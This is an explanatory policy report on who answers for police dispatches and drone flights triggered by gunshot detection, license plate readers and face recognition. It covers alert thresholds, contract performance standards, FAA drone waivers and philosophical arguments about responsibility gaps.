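# Accountability for police and drone dispatches triggered by automated detection systems

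## How an alert becomes a police dispatch or a drone flight

Police departments, especially in the United States, use automated detection systems to find crimes and wanted people without waiting for anyone to call. Microphones on light poles pick up gunfire, cameras read license plates or compare passing faces with a list of wanted people, and software scans security video for guns. When a system detects one of its targets, it sends an alert, which may bring armed officers to an address or launch a camera drone. Some alerts are wrong. A firecracker can bring officers who expect a gunman, and police can stop a man because his face resembles his brother's. Accountability here is the question of who must answer for such results when software and standing orders determine much of what a dispatcher used to decide.

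A Detection can lead to a police response in up to seven steps. A sensor records a sound or an image. A classifier, software that sorts recordings into categories, gives it a label or a score. If the score passes the trigger threshold, the level at which the system reacts, the case moves forward. In some systems, a person then checks it. An alert then goes out. The department's dispatch rule, its policy on what response an alert receives and whether anyone may decline to send it, determines what happens next. The response is the last step.

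### What the systems detect and whom they notify

The best-known gunshot detection system is ShotSpotter, made by the California company SoundThinking. It has over 170 customers, according to SoundThinking's *4Q25 Earnings Call Transcript*. A typical installation has fifteen to twenty microphones per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). The system locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so a microphone that picks up the bang one second before another is about 340 meters closer to it. That difference places the source somewhere along a curve, and a second difference, from a third microphone, gives another curve that crosses the first near the source. In a city, the sound also bounces off buildings, which changes the arrival times. According to the New York Police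 Department's *ShotSpotter* (2026), once at least three sensors have picked up a gunshot-like sound, SoundThinking's analysts receive the location and a short clip with one second of audio before and after the bang. They listen to the clip and alert the police if they think it was gunfire.

A license plate reader's camera turns the image of a plate into text, and a computer checks it against a list of plates from stolen or wanted vehicles. In New York, a match sends an alert to the tablet in a patrol car, and NYPD's *License Plate Readers* (2026) requires the officer to verify the match.

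Live face recognition also depends on a watchlist. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in the High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how London's Metropolitan Police use the technology. Movable cameras capture the faces of passers-by, software turns each face into numerical values, and the system compares those values with the faces on the watchlist. If the comparison reaches a pre-set score, officers see the two images side by side and decide what to do, if anything. The system immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) gives a reporter's eyewitness account of one deployment. An officer in a control van received an alert, and officers nearby approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go.

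Weapon-detection software scans video from ordinary security cameras, often in schools, for the shape of a gun. Its alerts typically go first to a monitoring center or the site's security staff, who may pass them to police.

### Thresholds and errors

With a lower trigger threshold, a system sends more alerts and misses fewer events, but more of its alerts are false. A false alert reports something that was not there, while a missed event is a real shooting, plate, weapon or face for which the system sent no alert. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is hard to measure for gunshot systems because most of their alerts are unconfirmed, meaning that police found no evidence of gunfire. The sound may have been a firework, or a shot fired by someone who picked up the casings and left.

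In June 2023, NYPD officers responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. They confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Precision that month, meaning the share of alerts that were real shootings, was therefore between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was true. Even these limits are slightly uncertain, because the NYPD also treats an alert as confirmed when a 911 caller reports a shooting, and callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

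People who write about these systems interpret alerts without evidence according to their own positions in the debate. In *Gunshot Detection*, a guide for police that thanks two people at the vendor for their help, Mares (2022) calls the view that most alerts are false "almost certainly untrue." But Mares also concedes that there is no good way to measure how common false alerts are, which makes "almost certainly" hard to justify. Max, who heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Chicago's Cook County, leans the other way and treats the large number of alerts without evidence as a sign that the method is unreliable. The numbers aren't enough to establish that either.

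They also disagree about which error matters more. Mares regards a false alert as a nuisance and a missed event as more damaging, because police never learn of gunfire they might have responded to. That view is reasonable for a dispatcher. For residents near the sensors, however, a false alert can bring officers who believe that someone close by has just fired a gun, and Max considers this the more serious harm.

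New York's contract penalizes missed shootings but not false alerts. Since March 2022 the company has had to score at least 90%, which the city calculates as alerts divided by the sum of alerts and missed events. False alerts count as alerts, so they raise the score. In July 2022 the system sent 95 alerts in Manhattan and missed 18 shootings, for a failing score of 95/113, or 84%. With 100 more alerts, all false, it would have passed with 195/213, or 92%. The comptroller's auditors did not report any such padding, but the contract gives the vendor a reason to set its alert threshold low and no reason to set it high.

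### Chicago's gunshot system, step by step

Chicago was once ShotSpotter's largest customer, under a three-year, $33 million contract from 2018 that covered twelve police districts. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, lost the contract in 2024, so Chicago no longer uses the procedure. But few cities' procedures have been documented as fully as Chicago's was in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The right-hand column below follows from the rules in that report.

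| Step | Who acted | Could they stop the dispatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors picked up a sound; an algorithm flagged it and calculated its location | Nobody | – |
| A reviewer at the company listened and classified the sound | Company employee | Yes |
| The alert appeared in an app used by police and the city's emergency communications office | Nobody | – |
| An analyst at a police district center reported the alert to the communications office | Police analyst | No |
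| The office gave the alert an event number and sent a unit | City dispatcher | No |
| Officers went to the scene and searched for victims, evidence and suspects | Patrol officers | Not the trip, only what they did on arrival |

The "no" entries come from Special Order S03-19, which the police department issued in July 2017. It required "an immediate dispatch" for every ShotSpotter alert, with the same priority as a gun crime in progress. The communications office could see each alert at the same moment as the police analyst, but the order still routed it through the analyst. In one passage the inspector general speaks of analysts "reviewing" alerts, but the parts of the order that the office cites give analysts the job of starting a dispatch, not deciding whether to. Officers with the app on their phones could drive to the location without waiting for the analyst or the communications office.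 Over seventeen months, police documented evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of the dispatched alerts.

The company's reviewer therefore held all the discretion before officers arrived, and it was considerable. Under the company's confidential operations document, which the Associated Press obtained and reported on in January 2023, reviewers had less than a minute to judge a sound. They considered whether it had the cadence of gunfire and whether its pattern on the screen looked like "a sideways Christmas tree," but a compelling recording could override everything else. The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time.

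SoundThinking presents this review as a check on the software, and it does filter out sounds. Most of those that New York's sensors pick up never become alerts. But a reviewer can also label a sound as a gunshot when the software did not. This happened in the case of Michael Williams, a Chicago man who spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge before a judge dismissed it for lack of evidence. The algorithm had labeled a sound a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot.

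Until 2011, the Associated Press reported, the company relied on local 911 dispatchers and police to review each possible gunshot. It then hired its own reviewers. This moved the judgment from public employees, whom a city could question or retrain, to a private office in another state.

### Four ways to connect an alert to a response

Chicago's procedure was an example of mandatory dispatch, a rule that staff must send a response to every alert. Mandatory dispatch is one of four arrangements departments use, which differ in what a person can do between the alert and the response.

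Under the loosest arrangements, an alert is only advice. London's face recognition works this way, as do New York's plate readers, whose hits alone do not give an officer grounds for an arrest. An alert can still influence what officers do. Shaun Thompson, one of the two claimants in the London case, was walking near London Bridge station in February 2024 when the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted that he was the man they wanted, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

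With one-click approval, the system proposes a response and a person must accept it before anything is sent. This matters most for drones. In a drone as first responder (DFR) program, police fly camera drones from fixed sites to incidents, often ahead of the officers. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from a US criminal justice technology testing center, describes a go/no-go step in most programs, in which staff follow incoming emergency calls and weigh the weather, the type of call, the distance and any competing calls before a pilot launches. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the live 911 call, runs through a mental checklist and then asks a pilot on a rooftop to fly. These checks require much more thought than clicking a button. When the request comes from a sensor, the operator has no caller to listen to and the launch button is already on the screen. How carefully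 the operator considers the launch then depends on how long they have and what else they can see.

Mandatory dispatch continued elsewhere after Chicago's contract ended. Under the Milwaukee Police Department's standing order, *ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (2025), each alert the company publishes receives a number in the dispatch computer, and personnel then go to the address of the closest parcel of land. A department can also send officers to every alert out of habit. New York officers went to all 940 alerts in June 2023, although the city's published policy has a member of NYPD Operations pass each alert on and another employee create the incident by hand, which might seem to offer two chances to decline. Where a city sends someone to every alert, the vendor's reviewer in effect gives the one-click approval by publishing it.

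In an automatic launch, an external signal starts the drone and no person approves the flight. CJTTEC describes gunshot detection as the usual trigger and automatic launch as the next stage of DFR programs. Manufacturers already sell products that do this. The signal can also come from a person. Police in Miami Beach, Florida, have been testing a feature for officers who want backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off and flies there with nobody at the controls. The officer has asked for help, but no one has checked whether that particular flight is sensible.

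"No human chose this" can describe two situations. After an automatic launch, it may mean that nobody acted. In Chicago, it meant that an analyst, a dispatcher and a patrol unit all acted, but none of them was free to do otherwise. The second situation is easier to overlook because, from outside, the people involved appear to be using their judgment. It also leaves them exposed to blame, since the dispatcher's name is on the record of a dispatch that the dispatcher could not have refused. In both situations, people made the choice earlier, when they set the threshold and either wrote the dispatch rule or switched on the automatic launch.

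### What there is to answer for, and who might answer

Accountability is needed for the alert threshold, for individual false alerts and what officers did because of them, and for mission creep, which is the use of a system for purposes beyond those approved. The threshold sets in advance how many false alerts a neighborhood will receive for each additional real event detected. New York keeps its plate-reader records for five years, and investigators may search them for a vehicle's "possible associates." This is an authorized use because New York's written policy lists it, but it would be mission creep in a city that had agreed only to look for stolen cars. The distinction is less clear in Chicago, where the inspector general found officers citing the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area in their stop reports, although the system was meant to report particular gunshots.

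Answering for something can mean explaining it, correcting it, or bearing a penalty for it, and one often happens without the others. Explaining a threshold means saying why the system reacts at that level and not another. Only the company could do that for ShotSpotter; as Max points out, nobody outside it knows how it taught its algorithm to tell a nail gun from a pistol. Correcting errors requires a record of them, and the NYPD does not track whether an unconfirmed alert later turns out to have been a shooting. Penalties apply to only some errors. If ShotSpotter misses its target in a New York borough in two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but that standard does not penalize the company for false alerts. In London, Thompson received a settlement over his stop, but it did not require anyone to explain why the match score was at that level.

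Those who might be held accountable each control a different part of the chain. The vendor controls the algorithm and, in New York, the exact positions of the microphones, which it does not disclose to the police. Its reviewer decides about one sound at a time, and Max notes that defendants learn little about who these reviewers are or how they qualified. A dispatcher whom a rule requires to send police controls almost nothing. Officers control what they do once they arrive, but not the gunfire warning they receive beforehand. The police chief can change the dispatch rule with a new order, so the chief is the obvious person to ask about it.

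A city council can refuse funding or attach conditions if the purchase comes before it in a form that prompts members to consider doing so. Chicago bought ShotSpotter in 2018 under an ordinance that lets its chief procurement officer adopt another government's contract, in this case one that Louisville, Kentucky, had put out to bid. Cities may also find it harder to drop a system than to buy one. SoundThinking told investors that integrating its alerts into dispatch, investigations and drone programs creates "meaningful switching friction."

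## What product documents, contracts and flight rules say about who decides

SoundThinking markets the drone part of this integration as running without extra staff. In *Advanced Gunshot Detection Meets Rapid Drone Response* (2025), a datasheet for police buyers, the company says that when an alert comes in, "the drone automatically launches" and often reaches the location within one to three minutes. The company also advertises "24/7 Automated Response" but names no department that works this way.

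### Automatic launch in brochures and in practice

A pilot launches the drone in Omaha, Nebraska, whose police department SoundThinking uses as its real-world example. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, a blog post by a former Omaha officer who gave a talk in 2026 with Frank Peck, chief pilot of the city's police air unit, describes the sequence. The company's reviewer publishes an alert within about a minute of the gunfire. The alert then appears on the department's drone dashboard, and a pilot can launch toward the location in about 20 seconds. The drone climbs to 200 feet and flies itself to the scene. Skydio, whose software Omaha uses to run its nine drone docks, also says that the location fills in automatically and the pilot launches from the alert. Both companies would benefit from describing more automation, so their agreement that a person launches the drone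 is fairly good evidence that one does.

It is unclear how much that person decides. Twenty seconds is enough to notice that the weather is bad or that the nearest drone is busy, but it is not long for judging whether a sound was gunfire, especially when the vendor's reviewer has already labeled it that way. It would help to know how often Omaha's pilots decline to launch, but neither company gives that figure.

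The word "autonomous" causes some of the confusion because it can describe the launch or only the flight. A guide from CJTTEC, funded by the US Justice Department, lists three ways to launch a drone from a fixed site. A pilot on the spot can launch it by hand, a pilot in a distant control room can launch and fly it, or an external sensor can set it off "with minimal human intervention." Only the third is an automatic launch. But the drone maker BRINC uses "autonomous deployment" for a system in which staff type an address or drop a pin on a map and the drone flies there by itself, so a person chose the destination and can be asked why. CJTTEC says police in Redmond, Washington, "mainly" operate their drones autonomously, which could mean that the drones launch automatically or only that they fly themselves.

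Miami Beach provides the best evidence that automatic launch is in use. The police department's drone coordinators told CJTTEC that in the department's body-camera trial, Skydio's software launches and flies the drone without manual input. They also said that most of the city's flights are still flown by hand, because the streets are tight and pilots work closely with officers on the ground. The control room is staffed even during automatic flights. The program keeps at least two people on duty during the week and on special event weekends, a civilian pilot and a sworn officer who handles the radio.

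Skydio calls the body-camera feature "one-click drone dispatch," but it isn't clear who clicks. If the click is the officer's request, the two descriptions agree. If someone in the control room must also click, Miami Beach has one-click approval rather than automatic launch. The department's account suggests the first reading. In both cases, the signal comes from an officer requesting help rather than a microphone that may have picked up a firecracker. SoundThinking, Skydio and CJTTEC don't identify any department whose drones take off on a gunshot alert without a person approving the flight, although CJTTEC uses gunshot detection as its example of a sensor that can trigger a launch.

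Other products would automate the choice of which calls get a drone, as well as the launch. CJTTEC describes software from Aerodome, now part of the surveillance company Flock Safety, that takes in 911 data, plate-reader hits and gunshot alerts. According to CJTTEC, the software can determine whether a 911 call merits a drone and then send the nearest one. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator makes that decision using a mental checklist. CJTTEC says it does not validate the product claims it repeats, so the software's abilities are still only a vendor's claim, and its use without human approval is unconfirmed.

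People also control launches where the pressure for speed is greatest. Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, reports on drones at Deltona High School in Florida that carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. The company behind them aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, but remote pilots deploy the drones. Arming them is a departure from published drone policies in Brookhaven, in Chula Vista, California, and in Montgomery County, Maryland, which all rule out weaponized drones.

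The number of alerts may weaken human approval more than any brochure does. Skydio's software turns each incoming call or alert into a marker on the operator's screen, and the company calls every marker "a potential launch." By August 2026 the software had processed more than 25 million calls for service, up from 10 million in February. Los Angeles police receive more than 9,000 markers a day, or about one every ten seconds. No operator can weigh each one, so unless software sorts them first, most will go unanswered and nobody will record why.

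Skydio reports that in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, a drone is in the air within ten seconds of a 911 call. By then the caller has barely had time to give an address, so the live audio, transcript and computer-written summary available to the operator contain little information. Each operator may also have to oversee more drones. Skydio chief executive Adam Bry argues that greater reliability and autonomous flight could let departments expand without adding an operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). A department's policy could therefore still require a person to launch each drone, even as that person has less and less time to decide.

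### What contracts ask of the vendor

A contract gives a city more leverage over a vendor than a brochure does, and Chicago gave up some of that leverage at the start. City of Chicago's *Area Acoustic Gun Shot Detection Subscription Service* (2018), the ShotSpotter contract, lists its procurement type on the cover as "Reference," meaning that it was adopted from another government's contract, in this case Louisville's of January 2017. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that Chicago's version was neither competitively bid nor an ordinary sole-source purchase. Adopting a contract saves a city time, and Louisville had at least tested the market, though for its own needs. Chicago never invited rival vendors to compete on terms it set itself, such as a penalty for false alerts.

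Chicago extended the contract more than three years past its original end date. In December 2020, eight months before the contract was due to end, the city used an option to extend it to August 2023. In March 2021, the police department asked for approval of a 5% annual increase in the price per square mile. The inspector general's count, which showed how few alerts led to documented evidence of a gun crime, was not published until August 2021. By the eighth modification, the contract's end date was November 22, 2024.

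According to the City of Chicago's *Modification Summary Report*, for a modification of this kind officials had to determine either that the reason for the change was unforeseeable when the city signed or that the change was "germane to the original Agreement." An extension of the same service will nearly always meet the second test, and neither legal test requires officials to consider how good the alerts had been.

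The elected council in Sacramento, California, authorized a one-year ShotSpotter trial in the north of the city in 2015 to test its effectiveness. It approved expansions in 2016 and 2017, citing the trial system's accuracy and reliability (City of Sacramento, 2025). Another gunfire-detection agreement went to the council in September 2025 and needed a two-thirds vote. Because the council makes these decisions, residents can find out which members voted for the sensors. In Chicago, the ordinance gave the authority to the chief procurement officer, whom few voters are likely to know.

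A council vote doesn't settle what "accuracy" means, however. A city would have to define it in the contract's performance standard. New York's 90% standard counts missed shootings against the company but not false alerts. That suits the vendor, but false alerts are also harder to confirm. A missed shooting can come to light when a wounded person reaches a hospital, whereas officers who find an empty street can't tell from that alone whether the alert was false or someone fired a gun and left.

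The count of missed shootings is also incomplete, possibly by a lot. In Sacramento, only about 11% of ShotSpotter activations in 2024 had an associated call from the public. SoundThinking estimates that roughly 80% of gunfire goes unreported, so it would expect most of the other activations to be real gunfire that nobody reported. If that is right, most shots that the microphones miss will also go unreported unless they hit someone, and the company's score will leave them out. If many of those activations weren't gunfire, they would still raise the score under New York's formula. In either case, a standard like New York's makes the system look better than it is.

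A city could narrow the gap by setting a contractual limit on the share of alerts that police trace to something other than gunfire. In New York, these made up 5% of alerts in June 2023. The city would receive a fee credit if the vendor exceeded the limit, and New York's contract already provides such a credit for missed shootings. The measure would be incomplete because police can't tell how many unconfirmed alerts were false, and officers who close cases quickly might rarely mark an alert as unfounded. But it would give the vendor a financial reason to avoid setting the trigger threshold too low.

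Outsiders can't check either number without the records, and the vendor has had a say in whether they may see them. Matt Chapman, who made a series of public-records requests to Chicago, asked for the audit logs of every ShotSpotter alert from January 2017 to November 2023. These logs would presumably show when a reviewer had overruled the software. The city asked the vendor, SoundThinking, for information to help it decide whether the logs were trade secrets. In a reply apparently written for the company, the sender reported finding no record that Chicago had notified it of the request. A company that fears copying by competitors has a fair reason to be consulted, but the logs are also evidence of how well its own reviewers do their job, which gives it a less respectable reason to object.

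Omaha keeps better drone records, at least according to SoundThinking. Footage uploads to the department's evidence account when a drone returns to its dock. The system also logs flight paths and camera activity, so if someone complains, commanders can check where a drone went and what it recorded. These records don't help a resident who never knew a drone was overhead and so has no reason to complain.

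### Flight rules and the responsible pilot

Police drones, unlike gunshot microphones, are subject to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US airspace. Its ordinary rules require a pilot to see and avoid other aircraft from inside the cockpit. A drone pilot can't do that, especially from a desk across town, so police need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes the current waiver, which lasts four years. About 87% of applicants choose to fly low, generally within 200 feet of the ground, where buildings and trees keep other aircraft away. The rest can fly up to 400 feet because they have approved equipment, such as radar, that detects other aircraft. Departments must report incidents, but they don't have to send the FAA regular reports on their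 flights.

The FAA began approving these waivers faster in April 2025. Most applications now take about a week, down from months, according to CJTTEC. A list that the digital rights group EFF obtained through a freedom-of-information request shows that over 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, had received the new waivers by February 2026. From 2018 to April 2025, the FAA had issued 976 waivers in total. Many of the agencies with new waivers have no drones stationed on rooftops, and EFF warns that a waiver does not mean a program has started. CJTTEC put the number of running DFR programs at only several dozen, though that estimate may already be out of date.

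A waiver does not show that the FAA has approved any particular trigger for a dispatch. The agency asks how the pilot will avoid other aircraft and keep the drone from endangering people below. Its guidance describes drone as first responder (DFR) as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations," and notes that departments mean very different things by it.

The standard waiver assumes one remote pilot for each drone. Omaha has special permission for a pilot to operate up to four, so that a fresh drone can take over when another's battery runs low. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that the FAA reviews such requests from police case by case and typically sets the limit at about four. Applicants must show that the extra aircraft won't make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely, but not that the pilot can still judge whether each flight is warranted.

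The proposed Part 108 rules would replace case-by-case waivers with standing approval for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). They would also change who is responsible for those flights. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls the new arrangement a "corporate responsibility model." The table compares the current waiver with the proposal, which the FAA summarizes in its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

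| | Current police waiver | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for safe flight | The remote pilot | The operating organization, with an operations supervisor in charge and flight coordinators overseeing the aircraft |
| Federal pilot certificate | Required | Not required for either position |
| Several drones at once | Case by case | Case by case |
| What the FAA receives | Incident reports, and flight records if it asks | Flight hours, malfunctions, unplanned landings, security breaches, and any operation causing over $500 in property damage |

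A good argument for the change is that when a drone launches and steers itself, the organization has chosen the software, the staffing and the number of aircraft per person, and blaming whoever sat at the screen would ignore those choices. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, similarly says the proposal better matches how organizations manage their drones. But the change may also make it harder for staff to refuse a flight. A certified pilot has a license to protect, which is a reason to refuse a flight that a supervisor wants. A flight coordinator without a license could still refuse, but would have little except the employer's goodwill to rely on.

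It is uncertain whether police would move to the new system. The FAA's proposal puts public safety in its "civic interest" category. According to DLA Piper, a permit in that category would require a government contract and allow up to 25 active drones, but not over the densest areas. Operators with larger fleets or flights over denser cities would need a certificate, which brings more FAA oversight and requires a formal safety management system. The contract requirement seems to fit a company that flies for a city better than a police department that flies its own drones. The proposal also excludes flights under Part 91, which covers the current police waivers, so departments could probably keep using those waivers.

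The final rule may differ on all of this. The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025. An executive order required a final version by April 2, 2026, but the agency missed that date. On July 10, it sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but the text was not made public. The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

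### Safe flight and the decision to watch

Suppose a firecracker sets off an alert, and a police drone films a family in their backyard for ten minutes before returning undamaged to its dock. Under the proposed rule, the FAA would have nothing to investigate, and the people responsible for the flight would have done their job. If the drone had also hit the neighbor's greenhouse and done $600 of damage, the department would have had to report it, and those people would have failed at their job. The family might well object more to the filming than to the damage.

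This follows from the FAA's purpose. As legal authority for its proposal, the FAA (2025) cites its duties to keep aircraft safe, use airspace efficiently and protect people and property on the ground. Its guidance to police treats danger from above as a risk of falling objects, although "protecting individuals" could be read broadly enough to include their privacy. The FAA advises departments that intend to send a drone to every call to consider fitting a parachute or buying a model that meets the standards for flying over people, because not every call is an emergency. This advice, which concerns the risk of a drone landing on someone, is the closest the guidance comes to questioning a mandatory dispatch rule.

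John Meehan of the FAA objected at a conference of public safety drone operators that some departments "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders while claiming to need a waiver for safety, according to Zoldi. One could make a similar complaint about false alerts, where sending a drone to look first protects officers but subjects residents to being watched. However, the risk the FAA weighs is physical injury, not surveillance.

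The FAA prepared a privacy assessment, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS) Operations* (2025), because the rule would collect information from "respondents who may be individuals or businesses," not because drones film people.

In comments on the proposal, ACLU and EPIC (2025), two civil liberties groups, urged the FAA to require transparency about these flights. They quoted the agency's warning that commercial drones will have little future if people fear intrusion into their private lives. The proposal would provide a little of this transparency by requiring operators to record each flight's purpose, path and assigned staff. Operators would not have to report the purpose to the FAA, though, and an entry reading "gunshot alert" would show what triggered the flight but not that anyone had thought it justified. Publishing these records would help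 residents ask about that, but it would not make the FAA, an aviation regulator, responsible for judging police surveillance.

State law addresses the decision more directly. According to CJTTEC, at least 18 states require police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance or to gather evidence, so a judge decides. They include Florida but not Nebraska, where Omaha sends drones to ShotSpotter alerts. Most of these states make an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, and police would surely describe reported gunfire as one. If the alert alone is enough to establish the emergency, the judgment of the vendor's reviewer, who has about a minute to assess a recording, replaces the judge's.

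## Theories of responsibility for thresholds and automatic decisions

Before the reviewer spends a minute listening to a sound, someone has already decided how closely it must resemble gunfire to trigger the system. Setting this threshold means choosing how many false alerts a city should accept for each additional shooting detected, a choice that better microphones can't settle. The threshold is easy to mistake for a purely technical setting because engineers can change it in software.

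### What a threshold implies

Let p be the probability that a sound was a gunshot. Let F be the cost of a false dispatch, and M the cost of a missed event, meaning the harm that a response would have prevented. If police respond, they pay F whenever the sound was something else, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If they stay away, the expected cost is pM. Responding is at least as good as staying away when

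pM ≥ (1 − p)F, or p ≥ F/(F + M).

If a missed shooting is nine times as bad as a false dispatch, police should respond to any sound with at least a 10% chance of being gunfire, but if the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Engineers can improve the estimate of the probability of gunfire, but the relative harm of the two errors depends on how much weight a city gives to each.

The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's confidence score may not be one. In Michael Williams's case, the software assigned 98% confidence to the sound being a firecracker. That score is a true probability only if about 98 of every 100 sounds with the same score are firecrackers, which is hard to check when most alerts stay unconfirmed. But a city can work out what its threshold implies without relying on the scores if it can estimate how many errors each setting produces.

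In an invented example, sensors pick up 10,000 loud sounds, 500 of which are gunshots. Setting A catches 90% of the gunshots and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500 sounds. Setting B catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 450 | 400 |
| False alerts | 475 | 95 |
| Missed shootings | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 49% | 81% |
| Score under New York's contract formula | 95% | 83% |

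If police respond to every alert, setting A produces 380 more false dispatches than setting B and catches 50 more shootings, or 7.6 more false dispatches for each additional shooting caught. A city that chooses A therefore treats a missed shooting as at least as bad as 7.6 false dispatches, and a city that chooses B treats it as no worse than that, even if the council never discussed the tradeoff.

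Overall precision doesn't show this. Setting A's overall precision is 49%, but only 50 of the 430 alerts that A adds to B are real. That is about 12%, which equals F/(F + M) when M is 7.6 times F. A council deciding whether to lower a threshold needs to know what share of the additional alerts are real.

Assuming the city learned of every missed shooting, setting A would meet New York's 90% standard and setting B would not. A city that copied this standard would rule out B even if no one had argued that a missed shooting is as bad as 7.6 false dispatches.

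The number of false dispatches for each additional shooting caught also varies by neighborhood. In a quieter district, where only 100 of 10,000 sounds are gunshots, A catches 10 more shootings than B and produces 396 more false alerts. With the same software at the same setting, residents there would put up with about 40 more false dispatches for each additional shooting caught. Audits can give a rough estimate of how precise real systems are, but they can't determine whether 40 false dispatches per additional shooting is too many.

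### Drones, armed officers and the people who bear the costs

The harm from a false dispatch depends on what the police send. Officers may detain or shoot someone, whereas a camera drone mainly intrudes on people's privacy. The harm from a missed dispatch also depends on what the police would have sent, because a drone can find a wounded person but, unlike an officer, can't apply a tourniquet.

Suppose a false dispatch of armed officers does 20 units of harm and a missed shooting does 100. Officers should go when the probability of gunfire is at least 20/120, or about 17%. If a false drone flight does 2 units of harm and a drone alone would prevent half the harm of a missed shooting, the threshold for launching the drone is 2/52, or about 4%. A department could launch the drone at 4% and send officers once the video or a 911 call had raised the probability enough. The best argument against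 this approach is that officers would reach real shootings later.

A 4% threshold also means that, among the least certain alerts, about 25 flights find nothing for each one that finds a shooting. The calculation gives the same weight to every flight that finds nothing, but a family that has had a drone overhead every week for a year may mind the next one much more than the first.

Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, similarly argues on legal grounds that the more lethal a police robot is, the less autonomy it should have. A camera drone could fly with little supervision, while a device with a gun would need a person in control. That seems right, but it doesn't cover mandatory dispatch, where a police officer rather than a robot carries the weapon. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, describe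 a scale of robot autonomy that runs from remote control to "executive control," in which an operator gives the robot a general goal and the robot works out the rest. An automatic drone launch belongs near the top of that scale. A Chicago patrol car on a mandatory ShotSpotter dispatch wouldn't be on it at all, so rules that cover only robot autonomy would miss the more dangerous of the two automatic decisions.

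Another weakness of the formula is that it adds F and M as if the same person bore both. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a philosophical defense of some autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller (2015) illustrate the problem with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but most people would find it hard to justify to someone in the million whose risk rose.

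Simpson and Müller conclude that a risky technology must leave the people exposed to it safer than they would otherwise be, and that its risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. For gunshot sensors, those people are the residents nearby. They are exposed to false dispatches, but they are also the most likely to need an ambulance after a real shooting, so the sensors don't necessarily leave them less safe. Whether residents are safer overall depends on how much the faster response helps, and this may differ within a single block. A shopkeeper who wants police to come quickly may benefit from the same threshold that harms a teenager who is often on the street when they arrive. An average for the neighborhood would not show the harm to the teenager.

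The demand for the lowest feasible risk is less useful here because a city can't minimize both missed shootings and false alerts with a given classifier. A better classifier would allow fewer errors of each kind, but someone would still have to choose between settings like A and B.

### The case for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with the example of a candle. If you use it properly and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Instructions, even unwritten ones, pass control from the maker to the user. Matthias argues that this way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Neither maker nor user can predict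 what these machines will do, so blaming either would be unjust, and giving up such machines is unrealistic.

One of the paper's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available, undermines this conclusion. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care to avoid false diagnoses of cancer. Matthias holds that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a healthy patient's false diagnosis if the program's limits were clear beforehand. But the programmer chose how many false diagnoses to accept for each cancer caught. That is a threshold decision, and a patient could reasonably ask for the reasons behind it.

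People can be responsible for a rate of error without foreseeing each error. Matthias anticipates the reply that errors are predictable in bulk, but dismisses it in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of elevators run near their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't fail. The same is true of a single alert, since nobody who chose setting A could have known which sound would send officers to the wrong yard. But they could have known to expect about 475 such visits instead of 95, and they can be held responsible for the difference.

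In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. Its programmers could neither predict nor control that decision, and the commander who sent it out didn't make it. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

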